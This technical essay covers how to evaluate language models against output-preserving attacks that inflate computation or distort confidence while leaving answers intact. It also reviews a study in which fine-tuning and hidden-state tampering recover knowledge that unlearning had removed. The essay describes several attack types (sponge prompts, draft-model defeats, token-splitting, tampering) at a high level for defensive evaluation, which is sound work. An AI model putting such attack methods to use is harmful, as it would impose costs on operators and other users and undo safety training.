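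An evaluation should also measure delays to other customers' requests. Wang and colleagues argue that one prompt that defeats speculative decoding can delay every other request in its batch. An evaluator can check this by sending ordinary requests alongside the attack and timing both.

### Run clean and altered inputs together

Each clean input needs an attacked version and a matched control with the same amount of random text in the same place. The evaluator runs all three several times in mixed order, so that a busy hour on the server affects them equally.

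Running the clean version twice is also useful. If a model samples its tokens at random, some answers will differ between two clean runs, and the evaluator needs to know how many before attributing changed answers to an attack. Counting them requires comparing the runs question by question.

An evaluator who searches for an attack can mistake noise for an effect. Suppose response times vary by about 10% around their average, and the evaluator tries 100 alterations that have no effect. The slowest of the 100 readings will typically be about 25% above average by chance. The evaluator should therefore discard the readings from the search and time the chosen input again. The random control should go through the same search, with the same number of candidates.

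### The worst-case cost ratio

The general form of an output-preserving attack maximises damage while limiting the change in output. If the damage is cost and the output is the final answer, the quantity to report is:

R(ε) = max over attacks a of [ Σ cost( a(xᵢ) ) / Σ cost( xᵢ ) ], subject to (1/n) · Σ cᵢ(a) ≤ ε

Here x₁ … xₙ are the clean inputs, and a(xᵢ) is the attacked version of xᵢ. cᵢ(a) is 1 if the attack changes the answer to question i and 0 if it doesn't, so ε is the largest share of answers that may change. Computation can be measured in tokens, passes of the target model, joules or seconds. Dividing one total by the other keeps questions that normally need very little computation from dominating the result.

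No search tries every possible attack, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true ratio. A stricter evaluator can replace cᵢ with a distance between whole texts or between token probabilities. Damage to confidence has no natural ratio, so the evaluator instead reports calibration error and AUROC for clean and attacked inputs, under the same limit on changed answers.

An evaluation for altered weights compares the suspect model with a clean copy. A customer without one can only compare the model with an absolute standard, such as an even load on every processor.

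### An example with invented figures

Suppose a company runs a reasoning model with speculative decoding. An evaluator has 1,000 questions with known answers and decides in advance that at most 2% of the answers may change. The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Clean | Random change | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Answers that differ from the first clean run | 0.7% (second clean run) | 0.8% | 1.8% |
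| Average tokens per answer | 500 | 520 | 900 |
| Tokens per answer, 99th percentile | 2,100 | 2,300 | 14,700 |
| Target-model passes per token | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Average confidence | 87% | 87% | 63% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

An ordinary robustness test would compare the model's accuracy without the attack, 84.0%, with its accuracy under attack, 83.6%. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy on 1,000 questions extends about 2.3 points to either side, so the difference would look like noise. But the attack changed 18 answers. Ten went from right to wrong, six from wrong to right, and two from one wrong answer to another.

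The attack triples the average number of target-model passes per answer, from 500 × 0.30 = 150 to 900 × 0.50 = 450. R(2%) is therefore at least 3.0, compared with 1.07 for the random change.

The average also doesn't show how uneven the damage is. If the longest answers need as many passes per token as the rest, those at the 99th percentile go from 630 passes to 7,350, nearly twelve times as many. An attack that does most of its harm on one question in twenty can leave the typical answer needing almost as few passes as before.

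Repeating the search with different limits gives a curve. The next table, also invented, compares the cost ratios of this service and another.

| Largest share of answers that may change | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The two services would look equal in a report that gave only the last row. But an attacker can make service A expensive while barely changing its answers, whereas making service B expensive requires spoiling many of its answers, which an accuracy test would probably catch. Jones and colleagues nearly produced such a curve by repeating their attack on speculative decoding at three penalty strengths.

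### How averages dilute an attack

The share of hostile requests in a test changes the average as well. If an attack multiplies the cost of a request by R, and hostile requests make up a share s of otherwise similar traffic, then:

average cost ratio = 1 + s · (R − 1)

*FragToken* (2026) shows this dilution in a comparison of several attacks on generation time. The strongest attack multiplied generation time by 9.51 when every request was hostile, but by only 1.88 when one request in ten was, close to the 1.85 that the formula gives. Another attack's multiplier fell from 2.18 to 1.12, a slowdown that an operator might attribute to heavy traffic. Average cost is the right figure for estimating the bill, but an evaluator who wants to find the attack needs the figures for individual requests and for the slowest few per cent.

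*FragToken* introduces an attack that also shows why a tester should count tokens and not words. A tokenizer can usually split a word in more than one way, and the attack makes the model write in unusual splits. The model generated 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long, while the visible text became 10.3% shorter. A tester who measured only the length of that text would have concluded that the attack reduced the model's computation.

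### Which measurements need which access

For each kind of damage, the table gives the cheapest measurement that would be adequate.

| Damage | Cheapest adequate measurement | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Reasoning tokens per answer | An account with a service that reports them; otherwise response times |
| Failed drafts in speculative decoding | Tokens per pass of the target model | The server's logs |
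| Lost early exits | Share of inputs that leave at each exit | The operator's logs, or a quiet copy of the system to time |
| Fewer skipped zeros | Share of activations that are not zero, then a power meter | The weights, then the hardware |
| Crowded experts | Assignments per processor, and waiting times of other customers | The operator |
| False confidence | Calibration error and AUROC on questions with known answers | An interface that returns probabilities or stated confidence |
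| Broken explanations | Agreement between the reasoning's conclusion and the answer, plus a human check of a sample | The text; for hidden reasoning, the developer |
| Refusals that a small push would undo | Targeted pushes on hidden states, compared with random ones of the same size | The weights |

The confidence row also lists AUROC because calibration error can stay low even when confidence no longer ranks correct answers above wrong ones. To compute a probe's score, the evaluator also needs the model's hidden states.

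Finding the worst input often takes more access than measuring its effect. Of the 19 input attacks that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list, 16 require white-box access to prepare, though six of those also work on other models. An outside evaluator with an ordinary account can measure what a known attack does to a closed service. But if an attack made for another model fails, the evaluator has learned little about what a search using the service's own weights would find. Developers can run that search themselves or let an evaluator run it on their premises.

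### What tampering with a model can predict

For a hosted model, the test in the last row of the access table is useful mainly if it predicts how well the model resists attackers who can only send text.

The best evidence comes from Che, Casper and colleagues' *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They studied unlearning, which is training that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions with each. Adding one model from earlier work gave them 65 models.

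They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five change only the input. The other six are tampering attacks, which change the model's hidden states or weights:

- a shift in the token embeddings, the numbers that enter the first layer
- a shift in the hidden states at a later layer
- pruning, which deletes some of the weights
- fine-tuning on harmless text
- two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, one that changes all the weights and one that trains a small add-on

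Each attack had to work on any question, so that it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer. The score is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing gives about 25%. The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
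| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone who tried only prompts would conclude that representation rerouting had removed nearly all of the knowledge. Fine-tuning restored most of it within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples. The method in the last row resisted tampering best, but its models had trouble writing fluent text.

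Che and colleagues compared the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. Team members at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then ran an input attack they had kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. A fine-tuning test therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what an unseen input attack could achieve, but this isn't guaranteed, since the secret attack did better on five models.

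The estimate is also very loose. For representation rerouting, it allows for 66%, while the best prompt attack reached only 28%. Fine-tuning restores most models to a similar level, so that level is a poor guide to which models better resist prompt attacks.

The gentler forms of tampering are more useful for predicting how well a model resists input attacks. Shifting embeddings, shifting hidden states, pruning and harmless fine-tuning tended to succeed more on models that were weaker against prompts. Che and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the worst input attack on each model from four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when the formula used only input attacks and 0.83 when it included tampering attacks, which raised the variation explained from about 59% to 69%. Correlations with the secret attack were weaker, and only those for pruning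 and harmless fine-tuning were still clear.

These figures rest on less independent evidence than 65 models suggests, because every model descends from the same original and versions saved during one training run resemble each other. Che and colleagues therefore do not treat their p-values as formal tests. They also repeated the comparison on nine existing Llama 3 models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to outperform the input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

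The study gives good support for testing hidden states and weights when the worry is that a model will reveal something it was trained to withhold. For example, the dissociated Llama model gave way more easily to both internal pushes and an optimised prompt. But the study doesn't support using such tests to predict attacks that increase computation or distort confidence. All eleven attacks aimed to change the answers, and the study scored correct biology answers or compliance with harmful requests without recording response times or calibration. Whether a prompt can overload one processor also depends partly on which experts share it, which can't be determined from the model's weights. Hidden-state pushes that lengthen reasoning might predict which models are vulnerable to long-reasoning attacks, but testing that would need a separate study.

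### What current guidance covers

Official and industry guidance covers resource use unevenly, and attacks on confidence hardly at all.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used classification of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Its index lists energy-latency attacks only under predictive AI, meaning systems such as classifiers. For generative AI, which includes chatbots, the availability attacks in the index are data poisoning and two kinds of prompt injection. A planted document that makes a model reason for longer could count as prompt injection, but a suffix that defeats a draft model has no obvious place, and the index has no entry for attacks on calibration. Vassilev and colleagues value white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. They leave attacks on the platform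 that runs a model to traditional cybersecurity, set no acceptable level of risk, and describe NIST's guidance as voluntary.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, gives more attention to the resources a model uses. Its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications includes *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. This entry covers unusually demanding queries and cites the work on sponge examples. It advises operators to set quotas and timeouts and to watch for unusual patterns of resource use.

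In the 2026 list this risk rose from tenth place to sixth. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the new entry centres on cost asymmetry, where a cheap request triggers expensive computation. Limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, so the entry calls for token counting, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents. The idea is older than language models. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses describes an adversary who makes a product consume excessive resources without having to "invest equivalent work". An evaluator could express this as a second ratio, the victim's extra cost divided by the attacker's.

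The new ranking gives three quarters of its weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents. Attacks that don't change the model's answers may be scarce in that collection, because a victim has to notice an attack before anyone can record it.

In its 2025 entry, OWASP advises operators to restrict or blur the token probabilities that their interfaces return, since these can help someone copy a model. Following this advice makes calibration harder to test, but operators could still give full probabilities to vetted evaluators.

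Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems must state each system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use. The system must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter its "use, outputs or performance". A severe slowdown could count as a change in performance. But the article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake", and an output-preserving attack causes no mistakes in the answer. The article includes no measure of time, cost or calibration and doesn't mention tests of a model's internals, though it says the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant aspects of performance.

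The article does support testing the deployed system. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which concerns the proposed version of the law, explains that the cybersecurity requirement applies to a whole AI system, and that a model alone is not a system.

Developers' reports on their models, called system cards, contain some of what such an evaluation needs. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports how resistance to jailbreaks changes with the number of attempts, giving a curve of damage against effort. In an outside test of prompt injection, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor. OpenAI ran many of these tests without the product's safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. That makes sense for testing refusals, but tests of cost should include the safeguards.

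OpenAI also adjusts its health scores for answer length, because long answers have more chances to earn points. Astra's answers on one of these tests averaged 3,185 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The adjustment covers only the final response, not the reasoning. The card's factual tests count errors but don't compare them with confidence, so they don't measure calibration either.

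Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has a section on white-box analyses of the model's internals. These analyses are part of a check on how far the company can rely on its own alignment assessment. The card also reports that the model matches or exceeds its predecessor on coding tasks at roughly half the cost per task, but this is the cost in ordinary use, and an attacker might still be able to multiply it. The card records how often the model declines to answer factual questions, which is related to confidence but doesn't measure calibration. None of its section headings mentions attacks on cost or calibration.

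### Expense, secrecy and noisy clocks

Running 1,000 questions in three versions, five times each, requires 15,000 answers. A separate search with 100 candidates for every question would add another 100,000. Few evaluators will want to pay for that many answers from a large reasoning model.

An evaluation can save computation by starting with attacks that other people have already prepared, on perhaps 100 questions, and searching for more only where those attacks change how much computation the model uses. An attack that uses one suffix for a whole task needs one search instead of a thousand. Tampering tests can also reduce the work. In the study by Che and colleagues, these tests needed fewer runs of the model than the strongest input attacks did. It is harder to save on measuring the tail, because with 100 questions the 99th percentile depends on the one or two answers that use the most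 computation, while with 1,000 questions about ten answers lie above it.

A ratio reveals much less about an operator's system than the figures behind it, since it doesn't disclose the number of processors or the price of a token. This matters because operators may object that router loads and acceptance rates reveal how their systems work. The operator can run the evaluator's inputs and return only the totals, which the evaluator can roughly check against response times measured from outside. The ratio can also be published without the text that caused it.

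Counting tokens or passes avoids noisy timing, because a busy server doesn't change the count. Outsiders who can only measure response time need to repeat the test. If response times vary by 30% around their average, an evaluator needs about 140 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% slowdown, but only a handful to detect a doubling.

### What monitoring can add after release

A test before release covers one version of a system and the attacks the testers could think of. Operators later change the serving software, attackers find new inputs, and a secret trigger may first appear once the system is in use.

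Monitoring can also reveal damage that builds up slowly. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note that some attacks raise energy use by amounts that look negligible at first but add up over time. A 3% rise in passes per token would be indistinguishable from noise in a small test, but it could stand out in a month of logs from millions of requests if the mix of requests stays the same.

Live traffic has neither clean copies of the inputs nor known answers, but an operator can partly make up for both. When a request takes far more computation than similar requests, the system can run it again with the retrieved documents replaced by neutral text and compare how much computation each run used. This requires an extra run and care with the customer's privacy. The operator can also send the service the same test questions every hour. If the answers stay right while the response time or the model's confidence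 drifts, either something in the system has changed or other customers' traffic is crowding it. These questions won't reveal an attack hidden in someone else's document unless it slows the whole service.

Continuous monitoring takes a lot of compute, but developers already do some. OpenAI monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, inside and outside the company, at what it calls "significant compute cost". That system looks for misaligned behaviour, not wasted computation. Token counts and acceptance rates are by-products of serving a request, so keeping them takes almost no extra resources. This data covers only attacks that people have tried, so an operator who wants to know the worst case still has to search for it.
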